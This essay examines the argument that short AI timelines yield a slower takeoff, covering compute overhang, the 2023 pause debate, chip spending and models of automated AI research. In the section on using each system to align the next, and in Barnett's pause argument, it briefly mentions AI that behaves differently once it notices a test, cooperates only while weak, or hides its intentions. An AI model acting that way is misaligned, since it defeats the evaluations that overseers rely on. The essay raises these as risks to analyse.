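In 2023 only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson described them all as Western, and thought most recognised the risks and supported safety work. They were also easy to identify, because nobody could hide the amount of compute required. All this should make it easier for them to agree to slow down during takeoff. There might be more companies later, because profits attract them, entry becomes cheaper, or staff leave to start their own. Some might be Chinese, and Hadshar and Davidson expected cultural differences and national security to make it harder for Chinese and Western companies to agree.

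The number of serious competitors grew quickly. By early 2025, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI was fighting the perception that it was losing ground to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. This supports the claim that coordination gets harder with time, but it also suggests that the favourable period was too short to be much use. To benefit from having only Western competitors, OpenAI would have had to reach takeoff within about two years of publishing its post, and hurrying might not have brought AGI forward that far.

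It is less clear that later companies would be less careful. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that later companies might be more careful if people come to understand the risks much better. Today's companies may also change. In a 2023 post, Altman cited OpenAI's cap on investors' returns and its governing nonprofit as reasons to trust its incentives. In October 2025 OpenAI added a notice that the post's information about its structure was out of date, as shown in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Anyone who had counted on those safeguards lasting until takeoff then needed to check what had replaced them.

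A bigger problem is that hurrying can attract competitors. One commenter on Altman's post accepted that short timelines might in principle help coordination, but thought OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse, because ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race. Suppose that without hurrying, takeoff would begin in ten years, and after eight years there would be too many competitors to reach an agreement. If OpenAI hurries and takeoff begins in five years, but its success brings in the same competitors after three, then the companies are no more likely to agree during takeoff than if OpenAI hadn't hurried, and they have five fewer years to prepare.

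The commenter also suspected that Altman was justifying something he wanted to do anyway. He may have been, but people with a financial interest in a conclusion are sometimes right, and we can infer little from his motives about how many companies there will be in ten years.

If coordination is easiest while there are few companies, they also have a reason to coordinate now, either by slowing down or at least by agreeing on what would make them slow down later. Alexander's argument about saving the lead is an objection to slowing down now, but not to making such an agreement. Companies that can't agree on conditions while they are few and similar may find it even harder once a few months' lead is extremely valuable. Hadshar and Davidson answer that clear evidence of danger could change the companies' minds, such as a safety test showing that a model can do something alarming. They list this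 among the main points on which people might disagree with them. I think it's plausible that such evidence would help, but a company that sees a dangerous ability in its own model may also conclude that its competitors will soon have it too.

AI's need for so much hardware may also help people who want to slow its development. A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post argued that chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software because they depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries. A few participants would be enough to slow development for everyone.

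### How hurrying could slow takeoff

Hadshar and Davidson thought that faster AI progress early on could make later progress slower, because a developer that uses all the available compute leaves less of it for a sudden jump. They thought it plausible that this overhang of unused compute was small in 2023 and would be larger later. A breakthrough in computing technology or a sudden increase in funding might abruptly expand the supply of compute. A ban on large training runs would also build up an overhang, since chips would keep improving while nobody was allowed to use them for the largest models. The leading company might therefore do better to use up the overhang as it goes, even though AGI would then arrive sooner. Hadshar and Davidson noted that this might not hold if the race between companies intensified.

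Alexander applies the argument to algorithms. If researchers find most of the easy improvements now, further progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Otherwise, an AI somewhat smarter than people might find many of those improvements by itself and quickly become far smarter, without needing a new data centre that someone would notice. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 leading to one with an IQ of 1,000, and thinks people could probably deal with the first but perhaps not the second. On his argument, research done now would lengthen the time between them.

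Releasing systems could have a similar effect. If one company keeps a powerful model to itself, another may release something comparable a little later, because information leaked or it made the same discovery. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the public then experiences a larger jump than if the first company had released its weaker models along the way. This is a reason to release models that already exist, but not necessarily a reason to train stronger ones sooner.

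### What a month of takeoff is worth

Even if hurrying makes takeoff longer, it helps only if the extra time is worth more than the time lost before takeoff. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons to think it would be. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and might do most of the useful safety work. Governments often respond to a technology only once it exists, and then need time to draft and pass laws. Ordinary people would also have time to learn to use powerful AI and to protect themselves from its bad effects.

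Their "takeoff" seems to begin earlier than Altman's. They say the most useful time for regulation is after very powerful systems are in use but before AGI. On Altman's definition, takeoff has not started at that point, so extending this period lengthens the timeline. If that period is so valuable, a company has a reason to lengthen the last few years before AGI as well as the years after it.

A commenter on their post estimated how much time with stronger AI one could gain by giving up time with today's AI. Suppose that developers pause for six months while chips keep improving, and that better chips and better algorithms normally contribute about equally to AI progress. When developers resume, they can use the better chips at once and so skip about three months of later progress. Not pausing therefore gives up six months with today's AI for about three more months with stronger AI.

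Let v be the value of a month during takeoff, measured in earlier months. If giving up six earlier months adds three months during takeoff, the net gain is 3v − 6, so hurrying is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two earlier months. The extra months may never arrive, for example because a competitor refuses to slow down. If they arrive with probability p, the expected gain is 3pv − 6.

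| Value of a takeoff month, in earlier months | Gain if the extra time is certain | Gain if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 9 |

Nobody has measured v. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He thought the field had seemed essentially stuck before GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's earlier language models, and that some of its early assumptions were turning out to be wrong. But the alignment researchers Alexander spoke to said existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. They said they could probably do better work with stronger models, but they didn't consider this an overwhelming factor and would have preferred to understand the current generation before the next arrived. One said the arguments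 for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

These opinions are compatible if v has fallen. Researchers lose little by waiting for better systems when they have no useful ones to study, but the early months become more valuable once they have systems they don't understand. The value of those months also depends on the kind of work. Testing a method for controlling very capable AI may be impossible until such AI exists, while training new researchers or negotiating a treaty can take years and has to start early.

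The exchange rate has another weakness. In the commenter's example, developers catch up soon after the pause ends, so the three months they skip are with systems only slightly better than those they already had. If they had paused in 2023, they would have lost three months with the immediate successors of GPT-4, each worth little more than each of the six months they gained. With v close to 1, not pausing loses the equivalent of about three months. Hurrying in 2023 would lengthen takeoff itself only if some of the overhang from a pause lasted until takeoff began, which is more likely if the pause comes shortly before AGI.

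The commenter also argued that developers who pause stop learning about AI, including things that would be useful for safety, so they may know less overall when they reach dangerous capabilities. How much this matters depends on what people do during the pause, since safety researchers could keep studying existing models while nobody trained larger ones.

### Using each system to make the next one safe

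A slow takeoff with short timelines could be the safest path and still be extremely dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson said they understood this part of the argument least, because it depends on how hard alignment is and neither of them was a technical expert. They repeated some reasons for optimism from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Researchers had once expected to build AGI by training systems to win games, which would have taught the systems little about human values. Language models already know a great deal about what people want, and in their basic form they do not pursue goals of their own.

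The main hope is that each generation of AI can help align the next. Existing language models can already help with alignment research without threatening humanity. They could help build a slightly better assistant, which should also be safe and could help build another. This is why Hadshar and Davidson value continuity even if takeoff is fairly fast.

The plan depends on alignment research being much easier to check than to do. A commenter doubted this would hold for systems smarter than the people checking them, because the checkers would not know which questions they had failed to ask, and the AI might behave differently once it noticed a test. The second concern is close to Bostrom's worry about an AI that cooperates only while it is weak.

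Errors can also accumulate. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, ten generations in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. Smaller steps mean more steps, so if twenty replace ten, the chance of failure at each step has to fall by more than about half to make the whole process safer. Slow takeoff might achieve this by giving researchers longer to check each system, but only if they use the time for checking and can recognise a failure.

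### Whether a company can choose a slow takeoff

A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post objected that companies such as OpenAI can choose to build AGI sooner but can only hope that a slow takeoff follows.

The commenter preferred to compare policies and did not reject acceleration. He imagined one world in which the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard. In that world, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies hold back and no chance if they accelerate. In another world, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from perhaps 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%.

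These numbers are guesses, though, and they determine the answer. They rest on the assumption that more time is almost useless when alignment is hard, but one could just as easily think it is most useful then. If holding back gave a 50% chance of survival in the hard world, with the other figures unchanged, holding back would come out ahead, 27.5% to 25%.

Altman's expectations about takeoff also changed. In December 2024, Time reported his prediction that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and that "a long continuation" would separate it from superintelligence. But in early 2025, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*, he said a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. He could still have thought that a slow takeoff was more likely with short timelines than with long ones. But a fast takeoff after short timelines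 is the worst result of the 2023 strategy, because people lose time before AGI without gaining time between AGI and superintelligence. Some safety researchers were already planning for this outcome. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes an imaginary company in early 2025 that expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years, and considers it plausible that better software alone would lead to vastly superhuman AI within another year.

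## Objections: compute overhang and the pause debate, 2022–2024

OpenAI's argument for short timelines with slow takeoff implied that slowing AI down could make it more dangerous. Many people who feared AI thought the opposite, and in 2023 thousands of them signed a letter asking for a pause. The two sides then argued about whether a pause would give people time to prepare or merely lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

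### The case for buying time

Two months before OpenAI published its argument, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who worried about extinction had spent years on the hugely ambitious project of making superintelligence safe, yet dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless. She wasn't sure whether any particular attempt would be wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably". The measures she had in mind ranged from cutting AI funding in general to halting certain kinds of system until somebody could show they were safe.

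Grace thought even a short delay could be worth a lot. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny share of them well. Governments that can't cooperate today may be able to in a few years. Public opinion can also change within weeks, as it did about Covid in February 2020, so a campaign that wins a one-year delay may later win a longer one.

She also argued that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries restrict human cloning without an explicit agreement to do so. These examples refute the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because countries that gave up strep A vaccines had no reason to fear an enemy that had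 them.

Many people thought slowing down was pointless because a less careful rival would win the race. Grace answered with a simple two-player game. A player who builds AI loses one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. The table gives one player's expected result.

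| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at only 5–10%, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But extinction is surely far worse than losing a race. If a catastrophe means losing a hundred units instead of ten, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 8%.

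Grace listed several reasons why faster AI progress might be safer, including that it might be smoother. She found them plausible but thought they could easily be wrong, and did not try to settle the matter.

### The six-month letter

The campaign for delay became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also quoted Altman's suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute, and said that point had come.

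More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the launch. The Institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, but Fortune noted that they did not explain how.

Six months was very short for what "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed. Besides safety rules, the open letter asked for new regulators, systems for tracking large amounts of compute, and laws on who pays when AI causes harm. Labs might draft some common rules in that time, but a government could hardly set up a regulator. The proposal also left chip production and most AI research alone, so a compute overhang could build up during the pause.

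### Whether a pause would teach people anything

In an online debate in September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave perhaps the strongest case against a pause. She thought that safety researchers learn mainly by trying a method, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would leave them testing their ideas on GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought people could already align fairly well. She compared this to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory that, in her view, achieved very little.

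The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers in a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4. Altman had sent a draft of OpenAI's post to Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares later published his comments. He wrote that if progress in capabilities stopped, researchers could spend many years catching up, for example by working out what happens inside existing models.

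Soares praised Altman for treating the risks as existential and for OpenAI's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI. But he rejected the plan to release systems gradually and learn from them. He expected a sharp change in what AI could do, whatever companies released beforehand. He thought people would then have to get some things right on the first attempt, and that experience with weak systems would help little with that. He suspected the plan was partly a rationalisation for continuing to do enjoyable work. Altman changed some wording, but Soares thought he hadn't really engaged with the main disagreements.

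Soares argued that if a sharp change will come from the technology itself, using up spare chips early won't prevent it, and hurrying just leaves less time to prepare. Belrose, by contrast, expected takeoff to be slow by default, partly because each increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement than the last, and she feared that a pause would make it fast.

### How large a jump would be

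Belrose pointed out that most proposals for a pause did not cover research on better chips. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, AI systems would run at least sixteen times faster after a ten-year pause. Developers could use the better chips as soon as the pause ended, and AI capability might increase suddenly. Existing models would also become more capable during the pause, because cheaper computing lets a model try many answers and check them. She thought almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs, so she believed a pause that caused one would defeat its purpose.

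The size of the jump when a pause ends depends mostly on what happens to the supply of chips. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year, about the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2025. A law then holds it at its present level, 1 unit, for a year and ends overnight. Without the law, the largest run at the end of that year would have used 5 units. Suppose too that developers can immediately use whatever chips are available when the law ends, and that growth then returns to fivefold a year.

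| Chip supply during the pause | Largest run just after it | Normal progress made at once | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as usual | 5 units | 12 months | None |
| Grows at half the usual rate | 2.2 units | 6 months | 6 months |
| Stops growing | 1 unit | None | 12 months |

"Half the usual rate" means half on a logarithmic scale, so supply grows each year by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. In the first row, people spend an extra year with present systems but then lose a year of gradual progress, and later systems arrive as early as they would have without the pause. In the last row, the pause delays everything by a year. Longer pauses widen the gap between the rows. After a three-year pause, the jump would be 125-fold if supply grew as usual and about elevenfold if it grew at half the rate.

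Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. At the rate Belrose gives, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. A fivefold increase needs a further factor of about 3.8, which has to come mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer. If chip design kept improving during a one-year pause but developers bought no more chips than before, the largest training run could grow by only about a third afterwards. So her argument depends much more on continued chip purchases than on better chip design.

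### Catching up or merely resuming

Having the chips may not be enough for rapid progress after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. If progress instead resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, a year's pause delays it by a year.

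If a model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would have been much worse than GPT-4, then developers need several years of better methods as well as chips, and a pause that stops them from learning those methods leaves less to catch up on. A very large training run also goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size. Better models help developers make further progress too, because they bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up their work. AI Impacts concludes that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between catching up and merely resuming, but can't tell where.

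This affects another common objection to pausing, that a careful company would lose its lead. A company that can quickly make up the lost progress after a pause keeps most of its lead but makes a large jump in capability, while one that can only resume where it stopped loses its lead but hardly jumps. Somebody who fears both outcomes for the same company is probably counting some months of the pause twice, once as lost lead and once as progress made up in the jump. It is more consistent to fear both when a law holds back the leaders while rivals catch up to them, because several companies may then jump at once.

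The size of the jump also depends on how the limit ends. In the first row of the table, if the government let the largest run grow tenfold each year after the pause instead of removing the limit overnight, developers would take about two years and four months to return to the old trend. Progress in that period would be faster than usual, but nobody would gain a year's worth of compute in a day. Belrose granted that lifting a pause gradually would reduce the jump, though she doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end when designing the limit, or requiring safety tests for large training runs instead of setting an end date.

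### Whether chip purchases would continue

Another writer, replying to arguments like Belrose's in 2023, thought a pause would reduce nearly everything that AI progress depends on. Companies would invest less in designing chips and building factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to be done in sequence, so developers could not make up all the lost progress as soon as the pause ended. He added that a pause obviously helps if AGI would otherwise have arrived during it.

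He also asked how quickly developers could use up an overhang. Suppose that without a pause, AI would take two years to go from fairly dangerous to extremely dangerous. A pause would shorten that period only if developers could afterwards make the same progress in much less than two years. They would have to install the chips, find enough electricity and complete several training runs, each informed by the last. If all this took eighteen months, people would have six months less with fairly dangerous systems before extremely dangerous ones arrived, which they might reasonably accept in return for a long pause.

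Commenters replied that demand for chips doesn't come only from training larger models. People bought graphics chips for video games before anyone trained large language models on them, and companies would want more chips to run existing models even if nobody trained larger ones. A realistic pause would also stop only the largest training runs, so smaller experiments would continue to improve algorithms. The writer had cited the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence that supply would limit any jump, but the shortage may just mean that manufacturers had planned cautiously, in which case they could catch up with demand during a pause.

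One of them calculated that after three years developers could train with about 32,000 times as much effective compute. He multiplied 64 for better chips, 64 for better algorithms and 8 for larger budgets. The chip factor looks far too high, because it assumes three new generations of chips in three years, each four times better than the last. On Belrose's figures, a dollar would buy only about 2.3 times as much computing after three years. Using 2.3 for chips instead of 64 lowers the total to about 1,200. That is still an enormous increase, but most of it now comes from the guess about algorithms.

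I think the commenters were right that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place. That would put the supply of chips between the first two rows of the table, but developers would still have missed the experience of training larger models. A government worried about the jump could also restrict chip factories, which would bring the result closer to the last row. One commenter preferred this because a factory that opens five years late can't easily make up the lost time.

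Pausing large training runs may also change what researchers work on. Some might work harder on building useful systems out of existing language models, which one commenter thought would be relatively safe because these models do much of their reasoning in readable language. Others might turn to quite different designs that need less compute, and a compute limit might then miss the more dangerous systems.

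### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, we might expect to see this in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, interrupted progress while the technology's main input kept improving. The search found no good example of progress then returning rapidly to its old trend.

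The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* mentions the American navy between the world wars as another partial case, but finds no similar pattern in the navies of the other great powers.

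AI Impacts suggests several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Scientists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors and researchers also leave a field when they think it has no future, and the researchers may be slow to return. The input may also stop improving if the paused technology was one of its main uses. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause than catch up quickly.

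The land speed record is an exception because its input, jet engines, had other buyers. Racing cars accounted for hardly any of the demand for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. AI influences the chip market much more than racing cars influenced the jet engine market, but a pause that let companies keep running existing models would preserve much of AI's demand for chips. The survey is therefore good evidence against the claim that any pause would lead to a jump, but weaker evidence about a pause that leaves the chip market largely intact.

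### A pause that never ends

In the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might also last much longer than its supporters intended if governments seldom lift bans. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would legally delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for the restrictions to end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett expected something similar with AI if companies had to prove that their systems were safe, because nobody knew how to prove that an AI was not hiding its intentions.

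Barnett accepted that more time would help safety research, but thought each extra year would help less than the one before. He expected the harms of delay to grow, including the loss of cures and wealth that AI could provide. He also thought a long pause would become harder to enforce. He estimated that people might eventually train human-level AI with an amount of computing that cost about a million dollars in 2023, and the price of computing was falling. Keeping such AI from everyone for decades might take a global police state.

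Belrose shared this fear. She put the chance of an AI catastrophe through a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%, but thought that if a global pause worked, the chance of lasting tyranny would be about 30–40%. With those numbers, even a pause that removed all the risk from AI would create a much larger risk than it removed. Someone who put the AI risk at 50% could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want the pause.

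Another participant thought Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny was far too high, since it depended on the kind of enforcement she had in mind. Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons through a treaty with inspections, without creating a world government. He also objected that hardly anyone wanted a pause that simply expired. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute and agree on lasting rules about which systems developers may build. Belrose replied that governments might never agree, and a pause in a few countries would then have all the disadvantages she described. Research might move to places with looser rules, and the researchers who cared least about safety might move with it.

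A pause can't both last forever and end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so critics shouldn't add the two dangers together. But the fear of a jump may prolong a pause. Barnett pointed out that the overhang grows the longer a pause lasts, so each year governments have more reason to put off ending it. This is another argument for deciding how a pause will end before imposing it.

### Altman's chip factories

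In January 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass et al., 2024) reported that Altman was trying to raise billions of dollars for chip factories because he expected a shortage. A few weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would raise close to that much, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment.

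Lovely thought the plan contradicted what Altman had argued about compute overhang a year earlier. Making chips far more abundant would bring AGI sooner and leave more compute for improving it quickly afterwards. Lovely invited Altman to explain whether he had changed his mind. The shortage Altman foresaw explains why OpenAI wanted more chips, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a shortage makes takeoff slower if compute limits how fast AI can improve after AGI.

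Suppose the world's supply of AI chips also grew fivefold a year, and Altman's factories made it ten times larger than it would otherwise have been. The factories would add the equivalent of about seventeen months of normal growth, so AGI would have to arrive at least seventeen months earlier to keep them from increasing the compute available when it arrives. If it arrived only a year earlier, people would lose a year of preparation and still face more compute than they would have on the original schedule without the factories.

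One of the plan's defenders argued that developers would use new chips as they became available, and so discover safety problems before anyone had enough hardware for superintelligence. Chips already in use for the largest training runs don't add to an overhang of unused chips. But this argument supports a steady increase in compute at any speed, so it gives no reason to prefer a fast one. It also doesn't address an algorithmic overhang.

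So the plan seems inconsistent with the 2023 argument, but Altman may have thought that the economic benefits of more chips were worth a faster takeoff, or that somebody else would build the factories anyway. Either reason would justify the factories without supporting the claim that OpenAI was hurrying to keep the overhang small.

### What the spending of 2025 and 2026 changed

Companies spent heavily on AI data centres in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI began to design its own hardware. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (June 2026) reported that the company had unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running models. Leading developers feared a shortage of compute in spring 2026. This fits one part of the 2023 argument, that developers who move quickly leave few of their own chips idle.

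Chips like Jalapeño may add less to a training overhang than one might expect from how many there are, because a chip designed to run models is not necessarily good at training them. But they would let a developer run more copies of a powerful system as soon as it had one. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that one copy could run on about eight. If so, the chips used for training could have run about 1,250 copies at once. Chips built just for running models would add to that number, even if they were already in use.

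The spending is harder to reconcile with the claim that reaching AGI sooner means reaching it with less compute in the world. That claim would hold if chip supply grew at the same rate whatever AI companies did. But investors pay for more chips when AI improves quickly, so companies that hurry can also make supply grow faster. Suppose that without a race, compute would grow threefold a year and AGI would take six years, by which time compute would have grown 729-fold. If a race raises growth to fivefold a year and brings AGI in four years, compute grows 625-fold. That is only about 14% less compute at AGI, and people have two fewer years to prepare. If AGI takes five years despite the race, compute grows 3,125-fold, and hurrying has made the overhang more than four times as large.

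## Automated AI research and the speed of takeoff, 2025–2026

OpenAI's 2023 argument for short timelines was mostly about avoiding a build-up of spare chips. By 2025 many researchers were more worried about another cause of fast takeoff, AI that does AI research. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so once a company's AI systems can do its researchers' work, those systems could improve very quickly even if the company has no spare chips.

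### Davidson's compute-based model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to put numbers on this feedback. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the compute used to train them, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The length of takeoff depends on the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them, and on how quickly developers can close it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thought the gap could be anywhere from tenfold to a billionfold, and most likely around ten-thousandfold. A ten-thousandfold gap would take four years to close if effective compute grew tenfold each year, but in Davidson's central estimate takeoff lasts only about three years, because investors spend more as AI becomes more impressive and because AI does more and more of the research.

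Davidson's estimate of three years was the middle of a wide range. He gave takeoff about a 25% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 20% chance of lasting more than ten. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year of the end of takeoff.

The model appears to contradict the claim that short timelines bring slow takeoff. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI would take 10^36 calculations with the algorithms of 2020. When he lowered this to 10^31, which brings AGI much closer, the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year rose from 25% to 40%, and the chance of one lasting over ten years fell from 20% to 10%. If AGI is very hard to build, developers will have used up some easy sources of growth before takeoff starts, such as buying a larger share of the world's chips. But like Forethought's comparison of 2027 with 2045, this result doesn't show what would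 happen if a company hurried.

### An explosion in software alone

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from better software alone. It could happen faster than the others because it doesn't require building factories.

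Forethought's 2025 papers on this loop adapt an equation that economists use for research in general. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. How strongly it speeds up or slows down also depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by

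2^(−β(r − 1))

When AI is doing all the work, each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

If r = 1.2, β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the multiplier is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, and the first five doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months. If this went on forever, the total would be 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, so on paper software would become infinitely good in under four years. The table keeps β at 1 and the first doubling at six months, and varies r.

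| r | Time until software is 32 times better | Time until it is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 11.6 months | 12 months |

Whether r is above 1 determines whether there is an explosion, but this matters less at first. With r = 0.8, the loop eventually dies out, but software still becomes 32 times better in under three and a half years.

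The length of the first doubling matters just as much, and it depends on how many AI researchers the developer can run. Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation that starts with 20,000 good researchers doubling the quality of software every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. If a doubling takes a hundred times as much work by the time AGI arrives, it would require four million researcher-years. A developer that had just trained AGI might be able to run 100 million copies on a tenth of its training compute, because training a system takes far more compute than running one copy. Dividing the work among those copies gives a first doubling in about two weeks, though the quoted estimate is about a month. If the first doubling takes a month and r = 1.2, the whole infinite series of doublings would take less than eight months.

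The series must eventually stop, because there is a limit to how much a given number of chips can do, and r should fall as software approaches it. But if r only fell below 1 after ten doublings, software would already be a thousand times better. A shortage of something that software can't provide, such as data or chips for experiments, could stop the series much earlier. The 100 million copies may also speed up research less than in proportion to their number, since some research has to happen in sequence.

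### Fast takeoff without spare chips

A software intelligence explosion is a problem for OpenAI's argument because it doesn't require a compute overhang. If a company hurries and builds AGI in 2028 with all its chips in use, it can run AI researchers on those same chips when training ends. Superintelligence might follow within a year, which would be the worst result of OpenAI's 2023 strategy.

Having fewer chips would still help a little. If AGI arrives when the developer has a tenth as much compute, it can run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so the first doubling could take up to ten times as long. In the example with r = 1.2, a first doubling of ten months instead of one would lengthen the whole series of doublings from about eight months to more than six years. OpenAI's argument is therefore partly right. An earlier AGI might improve more slowly because fewer copies of it would be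 working, but only if hurrying leaves developers with less compute when they reach AGI. The spending race of 2025 and 2026 makes that doubtful.

### Experiments that need chips

The usual objection to a software explosion is that research takes more than thinking. The forecaster Ege Erdil, among others, has argued that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, so millions of extra AI workers would spend most of their time waiting to use chips.

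Economists describe this with a number, ρ, that measures how well one input can replace another. If research output depends equally on labour L and compute for experiments C, it is

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add to output. Davidson used −0.5, a value from comparable parts of the economy. If compute (C) stays at 1 and labour grows a hundredfold, output grows only 3.3-fold, and even unlimited labour could not raise it more than fourfold. That limit would be higher if compute mattered less than labour, rising to a hundredfold if compute's weight were 10% instead of 50%.

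Defenders of the software explosion can reply that better software also lets experiments use less compute, so C doesn't really stay fixed. This is a good reply for small experiments but a weaker one for the largest training runs, which always use about as many chips as the developer has. Scott Alexander tried different settings of Davidson's model on Astral Codex Ten and thought that only unrealistically severe bottlenecks would prevent an explosion. He added that having 100 million AI workers would be so unusual that the bottlenecks might be unusual too.

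Economic growth could also relieve the bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes the model's growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Six years would still be a slow takeoff by many people's standards, and much longer than the months some expect from software alone.

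### Physical trials and slow adoption

Even a superintelligence might have to wait for tests in the physical world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates AI systems that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. Luuk defines a system's intelligence as the chance that it picks the best hypothesis available; otherwise, it picks one at random. Each test takes the same time, whichever system chose it.

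If half of all hypotheses are productive, a system that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time finds the next productive one only 1.7 times as fast as a system that does so 10% of the time, because random guesses often work too. If 1% are productive, the smarter system is about 8.3 times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast, however hard the problem is. Luuk calls the result a "fast-takeoff dilemma". Intelligence gives a large speed-up only where most hypotheses fail, but progress there can still be slow because the tests take time. Even a system that always chose best needed 902 units of time in the simulations of physical research, against 9.4 in the digital ones, because each physical test took a hundred times as long.

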